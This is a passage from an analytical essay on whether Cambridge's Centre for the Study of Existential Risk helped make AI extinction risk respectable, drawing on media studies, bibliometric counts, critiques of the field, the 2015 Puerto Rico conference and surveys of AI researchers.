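Price had better luck in January 2013, when *The New York Times* published his essay *My Route to Existential Risk* on its opinion blog (Price, 2013). He described how he met Tallinn and saw a role for himself as a "catalyst" between Tallinn and Rees, and their circles. The essay opens in a Copenhagen taxi he shared with Tallinn, and later describes Cambridge academics at Trinity shaking Tallinn's hand, grateful for video calls with their grandchildren. CSER has kept the text on its website.

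Price probably would not have got this space in the press without a professorship. He had no research on AI to report, but he had a chair at Cambridge, a famous co-founder and a good story. A Sydney chair might have helped him nearly as much, since he was a well-known philosopher before he moved.

People already worried about AI were pleased. In the LessWrong discussion *[LINK] NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI*, one reader called Price's essay one of the only mainstream articles to get the point about how AI is dangerous, and praised him for leaving out the *Terminator* and understanding that a machine could be dangerous without being malicious. Others recommended his work on time and on truth. The person who posted the link found nothing in the essay new to the forum, but was glad to see the subject get more mainstream attention.

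The same people were dismayed by *New York Times* readers' comments on the essay. They thought most of the commenters had missed the argument or repeated stock objections, and that other readers were upvoting the worst comments. One forum member urged the others to leave comments of their own, and at least one did. These are partisan judgements of a comment section, so they deserve little weight. But many readers apparently still found AI risk ridiculous after a Cambridge professor had explained it carefully in the newspaper.

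Reporters were more willing to accept the founders as authorities on catastrophe in general. The Independent introduced them and their colleagues as a "distinguished panel" and listed their titles. Scientific American interviewed Rees and counted the centre's contributors among "the world's greatest minds". In 2014 the South China Morning Post described a takeover by supercomputers and conceded that it sounded like a Hollywood plot, but reported the founders' view that such risks "are real and deserve serious study".

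For AI the benefit was smaller, because Rees was the most eminent of the three and AI was not his main worry. Ó hÉigeartaigh told LessWrong readers that Rees put biological risks first. When Brooke Gladstone interviewed Rees for WNYC Studios, in a programme that began with a clip from *The Terminator*, he went through nuclear war, bioterrorism, pandemics, cyberterrorism and climate change before he came to computer networks that might "develop a mind of their own". He added that this might or might not be science fiction, which was a rather weak endorsement for listeners wondering whether to take AI risk seriously.

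### Counts of coverage over time

Individual stories can't show whether coverage changed in general, and the longest series of figures covers a single newspaper. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched everything *The New York Times* published between January 1986 and mid-2016, more than three million articles. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers rated how optimistic each paragraph was and marked which of various hopes and fears it expressed, including the fear of losing control of AI. A fear counted if even one worker marked it. In a test on a different fear, about military uses of AI, this rule produced roughly one false positive in every five paragraphs.

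AI coverage rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by about two or three to one over the thirty years. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the period. Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in posts on Reddit from 2010 to 2015.

The surge in AI coverage began in 2009, three years before CSER's launch, which makes it hard to argue that Cambridge started the change. Fast and Horvitz don't claim to know the cause, but they point to progress in neural networks and to a front-page story in *The New York Times* about a meeting at Asilomar in California, where computer scientists had debated whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind the meeting, so he isn't a neutral judge of its importance. Still, established AI researchers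 had put the worry on the front page before CSER launched.

The figures can't rule out an effect in 2012 either. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a handful of extra articles could make any year look like a turning point. The measure also ignores whether an article was serious. They gave Skynet, the villainous computer system of the *Terminator* films, as an example of what counted as loss of control, so a "Terminator centre" story would have scored the same as a careful report. Attention grew, but it may or may not have brought acceptance.

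*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) summarises several other long-run studies. One found that coverage in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* grew more critical as AI became a common news subject in the mid-2010s. Another covered 1956 to 2018 and found that most AI news was positive. These findings are compatible, since coverage can become more critical and still be positive overall. In five American newspapers between 2009 and 2018, a period that includes CSER's best-publicised years, AI news was mainly about business and technology rather than human extinction.

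A later change followed the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) uses frame semantics, which groups words by the situation they evoke. For example, "risk", "harm" and "safe" all evoke a situation in which something might go wrong. The share of AI articles with at least one frame of danger rose from 37.7 per cent before the release to 44.8 per cent after it, far more than chance would explain. But these frames also included deception, weapons and crime, so an article about students cheating could be counted alongside one about extinction.

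Existential risk was still a minor theme. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The language model GPT-4o picked out the 16,312 articles that reported some harm or danger from AI, then sorted the dangers into categories. An article could fall into several categories.

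| Kind of risk | Share of articles reporting a negative impact |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential category included extinction, loss of control and AI that works against human interests. It accounted for about 1,180 articles, or less than 3 per cent of the 42,853 AI articles whose text the researchers could obtain. Nearly three-quarters of the articles they wanted were unavailable, often because of paywalls, and when they checked a sample by hand, they found that GPT-4o had put about 15 per cent of the harms in a plainly wrong category. The figure is therefore approximate, but the true share would have to be several times higher for existential risk to be a leading theme.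 Europe had one of the highest shares, at 9 per cent, but the Middle East's was about as high, so the European figure is not good evidence of Cambridge's influence.

Allaham and colleagues pooled nearly three years of articles, so they can't say when existential risk became more common in the coverage. One country's newspapers also can't represent the press as a whole. When the same team compared six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), they found that attention to nearly every kind of AI risk differed significantly between countries.

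Newer research has not filled the gap. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) examines a cautionary bias in North American AI news. For one of its measures, a language model labels each story's treatment of AI as positive, negative or neutral, so stories about plagiarism and extinction could both be labelled negative. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), another group sorted AI news into four narratives, including existential risk. This suggests that media researchers now see existential risk as a standard way to write about AI, but not that most journalists accept it.

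The clearest measured changes are the growth in AI coverage from 2009 and its shift towards danger after ChatGPT's release. Fear of losing control of AI also grew in the years up to 2016. Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings in 2014 could have contributed to this, and Fast and Horvitz quote a 2015 article about the two men's worries. No published study seems to have looked for or found a change at 2012.

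### A count that could isolate Cambridge

Such a study would need every article about AI catastrophe in a dozen or more newspapers, from about 2008 to 2016. One group of coders would read copies with the dates, universities and speakers' names removed, and record whether the journalist treated the danger as a joke, an open question or an established fact. Other coders would record whom each article quoted, in what order, and where those people worked.

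The sample of articles would have to exclude the launch stories, because otherwise the University's own publicity would count as evidence that the publicity had worked. The test would be whether other articles became more serious during 2013, after the launch but before the warnings from Hawking and Musk, and whether tone improved more at newspapers that had covered CSER than at those that had not. That comparison would still be imperfect, because editors who chose to cover CSER may already have been more open to the subject.

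Hawking would be especially hard to classify. He was a Cambridge scientist and an adviser to CSER, but he was famous enough worldwide to get press attention without either connection. The estimate of Cambridge's effect might depend mostly on whether the coders counted him as part of Cambridge.

### When prestige became the complaint

On 5 July 2023 *The Washington Post* published an article headlined "How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse". In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) considered the article dismissive. The article described existential risk from AI as purely hypothetical and traced the idea to thought experiments "at the fringes of tech culture". Some of the critics it quoted thought the claims "sound closer to a religion than research".

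In 2012 journalists had found it funny that a great university would bother with such risks. The *Post*'s headline was about how elite universities had become fixated on them. The *Post* was hostile, but it recognized that these universities were paying attention to the subject. The headline also exposes a weakness in the founders' plan. They expected a famous university to make the idea look better, but a reader who already thinks the idea is foolish can conclude that enthusiasts have captured the university. Cambridge deserves only a small part of the credit or the blame, though, because the headline named Stanford and the complaint was about elite universities in general.

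Price spent most of his reply on an editorial in *Nature* that made a similar complaint. He defended the subject's standing by pointing to leading AI scientists, especially Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The BBC had chosen Russell to give the 2021 Reith Lectures, its most prestigious annual talks. Nine years earlier, it had illustrated the same worry with a Terminator. The BBC invited Russell before ChatGPT was released and, unlike CSER's founders, he was an AI researcher.

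### Who speaks for AI risk now

In a 2024 article for the Reuters Institute, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen noted that pictures from the *Terminator* films still turned up in news coverage and that many people in the industry complained of relentlessly negative coverage. But he read the research as showing that industry sources tend to lead AI coverage and that journalists often take their claims at face value. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research on three newspapers, in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, from 2020 to 2023, which found their reporting more critical than the usual complaint about hype suggests.

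If industry sources lead the coverage, even prestigious university centres are at a disadvantage as authorities. No one seems to have published a count of whom major outlets quoted on AI catastrophe in 2025 and 2026, or of how often CSER and CFI appeared. The little evidence available suggests that Cambridge was not a main source. The CBS News report of September 2026 on the chance of AI killing everyone covered an estimate by Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, and mentioned a letter from employees of AI companies.

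Critics have chosen similar targets. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls the existential-risk thesis mainly an ideological distraction from the concentration of computing power and from surveillance by technology companies. He identifies the thesis's main statements in 2025 as *AI 2027*, a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2012 that institute was still called the Singularity Institute and had no university behind it and little press attention.

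## Whether existential risk became an academic field

Journalists can make a subject famous, but scholars have to make it a field. In 2013 Bostrom suggested that there were fewer academic publications on human extinction than on dung beetles, a remark that Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues recalled in *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (2020). Researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere now call their subject existential risk studies. An established field would usually have:

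- journals that regularly publish its work, perhaps including one of its own;
- citations from people who work on other things;
- regular conferences;
- textbooks, and some agreement about its history;
- degrees, though these depend on what universities will pay for as well as on what scholars think.

By these tests, existential risk studies is a small field with some serious gaps. It has plenty of papers, a few conferences and an introductory textbook, but it has no journal of its own, and there is little evidence that outsiders rely on its work.

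### Two counts of the literature

CSER built a large bibliography of publications on existential risk. Shackelford and colleagues searched Scopus, a database mainly of journal articles, for 29 words and phrases, including "existential risk", "doomsday" and "end of the world". They also searched reference lists for eight of these. Volunteers then read titles and abstracts and decided whether each publication was about extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or a catastrophe that would kill at least about 10 million people. A paper on the chance of an asteroid killing everyone counted, but a paper on the geology of a past impact did not. CSER's published rules list fifteen kinds of risk and concentrate on ten. The other five include permanent totalitarian rule, alien intelligence and the shutdown of a simulated universe.

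The volunteers often disagreed. By the end of August 2018, 51 people had assessed 10,001 of the 12,635 publications in the database, and at least one person thought 2,313 of them relevant. Two or more people had assessed 5,961 publications. At least one person judged 1,722 of those relevant, but two people did so for only 628. Agreement was above average for papers on AI and biotechnology, but not for papers on war or ecosystem failure. Shackelford and colleagues thought some risks might define the field more than others, and warned against neglecting the rest. Disagreement about which papers belong to a field makes its growth hard to measure, though it doesn't mean the field is bad.

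They also used the volunteers' decisions to train a neural network to find new papers. When they set it to catch about 96 per cent of the relevant ones, only about a quarter of the papers it suggested were relevant, so people still decide what goes into the bibliography.

A later count, *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), used only two phrases. Three of the nine authors worked at CSER, so the count again came from people within the field.

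| | Shackelford and colleagues | Jehn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Scopus | OpenAlex, an open-access catalogue |
| Search terms | 29 words and phrases | "Global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" |
| Where they searched | Titles, abstracts and keywords, plus reference lists for eight phrases | Titles, abstracts and any available full text |
| Date of the count | 31 August 2018 | 3 July 2024 |
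| Documents found | 12,635 | 3,437 |
| Documents kept | 2,313 of the 10,001 assessed | 1,105 |
| Trend | Long-term growth, with an apparent fall after 2010 | About 10 a year in 2010, more than 150 in 2023 |

### Whether growth changed after 2012

Jehn and colleagues' figures show that the yearly number of documents grew about fifteenfold after 2010. CSER may have contributed, but steady growth of about 23 per cent a year would also turn 10 documents into 150 in thirteen years, with no change when CSER appeared. Around 2012 the yearly totals were also still so low that a single edited book could distort them.

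Shackelford and colleagues, by contrast, noticed an apparent rapid rise after 2000 and rapid fall after 2010, which surprised them and they did not explain. Their trend line for relevant publications can't confirm or rule out these changes because it is a quadratic, a smooth curve that cannot bend suddenly in a particular year. Jehn and colleagues say that the CSER bibliography has the same overall trend as their data. That may be true over several decades, but the two accounts conflict for the years just before and after CSER's launch.

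Even a clear jump after 2012 would be hard to credit to Cambridge. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) dates the deep learning revolution to the same year, when better hardware made large neural networks practical. It also suggests that publicity for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised, may have contributed to the later growth in AI safety research and funding.

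### Cambridge's share, and Oxford's

Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contributed around 60 per cent of the publications in Jehn and colleagues' review. Cambridge's share is harder to establish, because OpenAlex records authors' universities but not their research centres. A total for Cambridge would mix CSER's papers with those of any other Cambridge scholar who used one of the two phrases.

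The best available substitute is Florian Jehn's *The 25 researchers who have published the largest number of academic articles* (2023), an online ranking of authors in CSER's bibliography. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, came first. Four of the 25 worked at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a non-profit that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, and three worked at FHI. Only Luke Kemp, in twelfth place, worked at CSER, though Émile Torres, in sixth, had been there earlier.

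One reader of the post thought its method mostly measured how researchers formatted and tagged their work. Another asked why Jess Whittlestone was missing, and Jehn found that the bibliography contained only one of her papers. Whittlestone had worked on AI policy at Cambridge, so the count may understate Cambridge's contribution on AI.

Oxford's lead over Cambridge is clearer in citations. Jehn and colleagues identify three works as the most prominent in the field: Bostrom's 2002 paper, which introduced the term existential risk; the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which he edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković; and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has more citations than any of them. Bostrom and Ord both worked at FHI, and none of the four works came from CSER. If the field formed around the writing that scholars read and cited, Oxford did more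 than Cambridge to create it.

### What a phrase count leaves out

Jehn and colleagues conclude that the subject is "firmly established as a research field". The number of documents is weak evidence for this. The team had to discard whole groups of documents that used "existential risk" in other senses, such as a danger to a patient or an industry. Many of the remaining documents mention the idea only in passing, and some attack it, but each counts equally toward the total.

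A few people may also account for much of the growth. Jehn and colleagues sorted the literature by subject into ten clusters. In two of them, on the field's foundations and on food supply after a catastrophe, a small group of authors published most of the documents. Output in those clusters could grow because the same people published more, even if they persuaded no one else.

Jehn and colleagues sorted the papers by bibliographic coupling, which treats two papers as similar when they cite the same works. A shared reference counts for less if many papers cite it, so a work cited by 100 papers in the set adds 1/100 to the link between any two of them, while a work cited by only two adds 1/2. The method is good at finding what the field's authors read, but it can't identify who reads them, which would be better evidence of acceptance. About half of the documents had too few references in common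 with the main group to join it, partly because OpenAlex's reference lists have gaps. Jehn and colleagues call the field partially isolated from other research communities.

These searches also miss work that would strengthen the field's case. Scholars studied nuclear war for decades before anyone coined either phrase, and most still don't use them. Much of the technical research on advanced AI appears on web forums and never reaches a journal. A low count would therefore not prove that academics rejected the field. Neither study measured how often researchers with no connection to these centres build on their results rather than just mention them in an introduction, which would be more useful to know.

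### What Cambridge added

Cambridge gave the field a place to meet. Jehn and colleagues found few conferences on the subject and give two examples, a series at Stanford and the Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk. CSER held a workshop at the 2018 Cambridge meeting to recruit volunteers for its bibliography, and the project put CSER in contact with many people it had not known. Meetings in Britain and the United States are less useful to people elsewhere, and the field remains concentrated in those two countries.

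Existential-risk research still has no journal of its own. General papers tend to go to *Futures*, and papers on AI to *AI & Society*. Jehn and colleagues would like a new journal, but they concede that the field may be too small for one, or may do better to publish in other fields' journals. Publishing elsewhere is harder, but it is better evidence of acceptance because editors with no stake in the subject have to approve the work. Ó hÉigeartaigh's review of the possible causes of human extinction, *Extinction of the human species* (2025), appeared in a Cambridge University Press journal. The press also published *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025), which links the subject to research on tipping points and complex systems. Nine of its twelve authors listed CSER as an affiliation.

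*Earth System Dynamics*, a journal from a quite different discipline, published Jehn and colleagues' review of the field. It also posted two anonymous referees' reports on the preprint, *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* (2024). One referee agreed that the subject could count as a subfield. The other disputed a claim that the field's emphasis on AI came from its origins, pointing out that Bostrom's 2002 paper had only one paragraph on AI risk. In the published review, Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that Bostrom's paper mentioned AI only in passing, but they still link the emphasis to the field's history. Goodstein thought cold fusion researchers had lacked this kind of criticism. However, the second referee recalled having considered writing such a review, so was probably not an outsider.

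CSER's circle has also produced a textbook, *The Era of Global Risk: An Introduction to Existential Risk Studies*, edited by Rees, SJ Beard, Catherine Richards and Clarissa Rios Rojas. Open Book Publishers, an open-access press in Cambridge, published it in 2023. Its chapter on the history of AI safety, by Burden and colleagues, describes the subject as maturing from "pure speculation" into "a rigorous, academic discipline". Burden and colleagues belong to that discipline, so their description is not independent evidence of its academic standing.

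But Burden and colleagues acknowledge in their chapter that Rees, in *Our Final Century*, placed two prophets of the singularity, the point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly fast, at or beyond "the visionary fringe". He compared belief in it to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect to be taken up to heaven. Burden and colleagues call his scepticism perfectly reasonable, because the ideas then had neither a formal framework nor supporting observations. Nine years after that book, Rees helped to propose a centre that would study AI risk.

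Beard, who works at CSER, and Torres wrote a history of the field in 2020 that divided it into three waves. The first grew out of transhumanism, the hope that technology will let people become something better than human. The second came with longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions, and with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The third arose through contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Jehn and colleagues' data roughly fit this division, since papers on foundations and governance dominated from 2000 to 2010 and work on subjects such as food supply came later. But Beard and Torres were participants in the field, and the last and most scientific wave in their history closely resembles CSER's own work.

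CSER's researchers have also made contacts outside universities. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Sundaram and Mani thank people at the UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council for supporting the drafting of their review. Such contacts may matter more for policy than for scholarship.

### Whether prestige sheltered weak scholarship

Some of the field's severest critics worked at its two best-known centres. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argued that its methods were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. On the title page Cremer and Kemp gave one affiliation at FHI and one at CSER. They welcomed academic study of extinction, which they thought overdue. They objected to what they called the techno-utopian approach, a combination of three beliefs:

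- **Transhumanism**: it is valuable to explore posthuman ways of living, such as lives as digital beings.
- **Total utilitarianism**: the right action is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone who will ever live.
- **Strong longtermism**: in some situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very long-run future.

Together these beliefs can make tiny changes in risk look enormously important. One low estimate of the number of future people is 10¹⁶, even if nobody ever leaves Earth. Cutting the probability of extinction by one in a million would then save 10¹⁰ lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive. Bostrom's estimates for a future of simulated minds are vastly larger.

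Cremer and Kemp believed this way of thinking had shaped the definition of existential risk. In Bostrom's typology, humanity's failure to reach technological maturity is an existential catastrophe, so a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They doubted that many people would group the two together. They wanted researchers to study how catastrophes happen separately from the ethical question of what the future should contain, and to let the public help judge the resulting policies.

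Cremer and Kemp also complained that the approach was unrepresentative. Fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey accepted consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp acknowledged that unpopular philosophy can still be right. Their objection is stronger against advice to governments, which affects people who don't share the adviser's values, than against philosophical papers.

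Their criticism of the field's methods is more damaging. They argued that the field had ignored established work on risk assessment, in which researchers examine people's exposure and vulnerability to a hazard as well as the hazard itself. In 2020, Beard and two colleagues had reviewed methods of estimating the probability of existential catastrophes and, according to Jehn and colleagues, had also criticised the field for often relying on flawed ones.

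Cremer and Kemp used citation counts as evidence that the techno-utopian approach dominated. Two papers by Bostrom had 1,046 citations between them, while one paper that offered an alternative had 24. Cremer and Kemp called the comparison imperfect. Bostrom's papers dated from 2002 and 2013 and the alternative from 2018, so his had had far longer to collect citations. His lead is about 44 to 1 in total citations and about 5 to 1 per paper per year, which is still large.

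Cremer and Kemp described conditions that could allow Cambridge's reputation to protect bad work, though they did not claim that it had. A few very rich donors, including Tallinn and Musk, had supported the field, its main centres were at elite universities, and its ideas were already reaching the UN and the British government. Researchers with that kind of backing can continue for years without convincing scholars in other departments, so the support that gets a subject out of a reputation trap can also shield it from useful criticism.

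Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru went much further in a 2024 article for the journal *First Monday*. They grouped transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and traced the ambition to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. In their view, the people building AGI use talk of safety and of benefiting humanity to evade accountability, while their systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They also argued that nobody can properly test AGI for safety, because nobody has defined what it is supposed to do. They wanted engineers to build systems for specific tasks instead.

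The argument about testing does not depend on the history of eugenics, and many people worried about AI risk would accept at least part of that argument. The historical argument is weaker as a criticism of CSER. An idea with bad origins may still be true, and the worry about machines escaping control also came partly from Turing and Good. CSER had a broader programme than the movements Gebru and Torres describe, but it was hardly separate from those movements, since Bostrom and Tallinn were among its early supporters.

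Defenders of the field can also reply that few of its researchers hold the whole set of beliefs. Cremer and Kemp allowed for this by calling the techno-utopian approach an "ideal type" and accepting that authors and texts varied. More importantly, people can worry about extinction without appealing to utilitarianism or digital people. Price's argument from false negatives still works if *H* includes only the deaths of people now alive. Both critiques are much stronger against claims about the value of a vast technological future than against the case for studying how to prevent catastrophe.

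### Dispute inside the field

Another reply is that it is normal for a field's own members to publish such criticism. CSER was still one of Kemp's affiliations in 2025, when he co-wrote Jehn and colleagues' review, which cites *Democratising Risk* and repeats its complaint about the lack of diversity. Cold fusion researchers, by contrast, rarely criticised one another.

The textbook also contains disputes. In *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, Sundaram (2023) questions Bostrom's image of invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been harmless or useful, but a black one would destroy the civilisation that drew it. Bostrom's possible remedies include much more surveillance and a global authority capable of "decisive action", although he concedes that these may not be desirable overall. Sundaram replies that this leaves out the training, habits and self-government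 of scientists. In the 1970s, biologists voluntarily paused some genetic experiments and then agreed on safety guidelines at a 1975 conference, before anyone had been harmed. Sundaram acknowledges that the organisers left biological warfare off the agenda.

Criticising Bostrom from Cambridge was probably easier than criticising one's own funders. When *Democratising Risk* came out, Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular in the field, that some colleagues had tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared offending donors. She said the same people had claimed that the techno-utopian approach didn't exist, or at least wasn't dominant. This is one side's account of private conversations. If it is accurate, criticism could be published, but it could also meet resistance from colleagues worried about funding.

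Disputes among a field's members also don't show that anyone else accepts it, since astrologers disagree with one another too. Disputes are better evidence of good scholarship when they change how people work, and there are some signs of this. Jehn and colleagues call the usual idea of existential risk "ideologically idiosyncratic" and recommend naming the field "global catastrophic risk" because that term's meaning is clearer. But when they looked for the field's most influential researchers, they still found Bostrom, Ord and Ćirković.

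## Whether AI researchers and scientific journals accepted the concern

Bostrom and Ord are philosophers, and Ćirković is an astronomer. A field led by people like them can publish papers and hold conferences for decades while computer scientists ignore it. That would matter less for climate change, where existential-risk scholars can start from what climate scientists already accept. But the specialists who best understand AI systems also build them, and they would have to do most of the work of making them safe. If they thought the danger absurd, papers from Cambridge and Oxford would change very little.

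Acceptance by AI researchers is a good test of the founders' plan because it is the hardest kind for a philosopher, a cosmologist and a programmer to win with a university's name. It wouldn't prove that the danger is real, since someone who is good at training neural networks isn't necessarily good at forecasting how those networks will affect the world in thirty years.

### Russell and the other advisers

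CSER's most important link to AI research was Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook. In interviews published by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Ó hÉigeartaigh named Russell, Price and Tallinn as advisers who had raised the concern that future AI systems might be very difficult to control.

Russell brought more prestige to Cambridge than he gained from it. He already had a chair at a leading university and had written a textbook that a large share of AI students had read. CSER gained a supporter whom critics could not easily accuse of misunderstanding the technology. It could offer him colleagues in philosophy and policy, but little prestige he didn't already have. It is also unclear whether CSER influenced his views or recruited someone who already held them.

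The connection may have been fairly loose at first. In January 2015, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* listed four advisers who had signed a letter about AI: the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. It mentioned Russell separately, as a Berkeley professor.

### The Puerto Rico conference

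The letter came out of a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept the press out and let nobody repeat a speaker's remarks without permission. The attendees included all three founders of DeepMind, the AI company Google had bought the year before; Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society; and Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI later that year.

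Much of the programme dealt with jobs, law and the prospects for human-level AI. The organisers also gave three hours to a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", on the idea that Good had put forward fifty years earlier. Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman spoke, and Shane Legg of DeepMind and Shanahan joined the panel. By contrast, no leading AI researcher had appeared with Tallinn at his Cambridge lecture three years before.

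The accounts of who organised the conference conflict:

| Account | Organisers | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Ó hÉigeartaigh's text on a Cambridge website, January 2015 | FLI and CSER | Tallinn |
| His text on FLI's website, February 2015 | FLI | FLI and Tallinn |
| FLI's conference page | A committee of eleven, with local organisers | "Funding and organizational support" from Tallinn, FLI and CSER |
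| CSER's later account | FLI | Not stated |

CRASSH, the Cambridge research centre that hosted CSER, published *The future of artificial intelligence*, which lists CSER as an organiser of the conference. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) signed a nearly identical version, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, that no longer mentions CSER as an organiser. CSER later credited the conference to FLI. Cambridge probably helped, but FLI seems to have been in charge.

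Tallinn's money is hard to assign to either side because he had co-founded both organisations. Ó hÉigeartaigh is nearly as hard to place. He became CSER's executive director in October 2014, but his *Curriculum Vitae* also lists a senior post at FHI in Oxford until April 2015.

The scientific committee probably did more than either organisation's name to attract AI researchers. It included Russell, Selman, Shanahan, all three DeepMind founders, Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. None of the eleven members gave a Cambridge affiliation. Before CSER existed, Horvitz and Selman had also co-chaired the AAAI panel behind the Asilomar meeting, which made front-page news. So some senior AI researchers already had their own reasons to discuss the subject and could do so through AAAI.

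A Cambridge centre may have made a small new American charity look more established to some guests. Nobody has published evidence that anyone attended for that reason, and researchers invited by Russell, Norvig and Hassabis had little need for that reassurance.

### What the letter's signers agreed to

According to *Research priorities for artificial intelligence*, a LessWrong post from the time, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the open letter and named Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who helped run the institute, as its contact. More than 70 people had signed by 11 January, including CSER's three founders. FLI now lists 11,251 signatures.

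The AAAI's magazine also printed it, as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with an editor's note that nearly 7,000 people had signed, including many of the association's fellows. The magazine credited the text to Russell, Dietterich and eight colleagues. All were AI researchers or founders of AI companies, so readers saw the subject presented by people in their own profession rather than by philosophers or cosmologists.

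The signers called for research on how to get the benefits of AI while avoiding "potential pitfalls", and they wanted AI systems to do what people want them to do. The letter did not mention extinction, and someone concerned only with who should pay when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian could have signed it in good conscience. It is therefore strong evidence that AI researchers accepted safety as a research subject, but weak evidence that they thought a catastrophe was possible.

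The Cambridge text about the conference was just as moderate. It covered jobs, legal liability, autonomous weapons and the need to understand how complicated systems make decisions, and it described human-level AI as "still decades away, or possibly even centuries". This probably made the alliance easier, since AI researchers could join without endorsing anything that sounded like science fiction.

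FLI organised a second conference, at Asilomar in January 2017, where participants drew up 23 principles. One of these was that people must plan for catastrophic and existential risks from AI in proportion to their expected impact. More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by the time CSER reported on the conference. Cambridge supplied some of the speakers. Rees, Price and Tallinn all gave talks or sat on panels, and people from CFI also attended.

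Cambridge people also went to AI researchers' own conferences. Ó hÉigeartaigh was one of five editors of the proceedings of SafeAI 2019, a workshop at the AAAI's annual meeting. The other four worked mainly outside Cambridge, one of them at the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. Many of the papers dealt with ordinary engineering problems, such as making a neural network reliable enough for a vehicle. Such workshops give Cambridge useful, regular contact with computer scientists, but the people who attend already care about safety.

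### What AI researchers told the surveys

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times, provides better evidence about the rest of the profession. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, invited people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. From 2023, she invited people who had recently published at any of five conferences or in one journal.

| Round | Responses | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
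|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% on two questions, 10% on one |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% on three questions, 10% on one |
| December 2024, published September 2026 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | 10% on the general question |

One question in the series is about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents estimate the chance that these effects will be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The general question, which AI Impacts added later, is about the chance of AI progress "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It has two narrower versions, one about people's inability to control advanced AI and one about the next 100 years. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that each respondent to the 2023 survey answered the question about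 extremely bad outcomes and one of the other three, chosen at random.

The latest figures are in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. On the general question, the median doubled from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent. Opinion probably didn't change much, since the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People like to answer with round numbers, so a small shift can move the median straight from 5 to 10.

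The spread of answers is consistent with a modest change. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that in 2023 between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In the 2024 round, 51 per cent did so across all three versions of the extinction question, and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance. These numbers are very large for a possible end of humanity, and they were already large in 2016.

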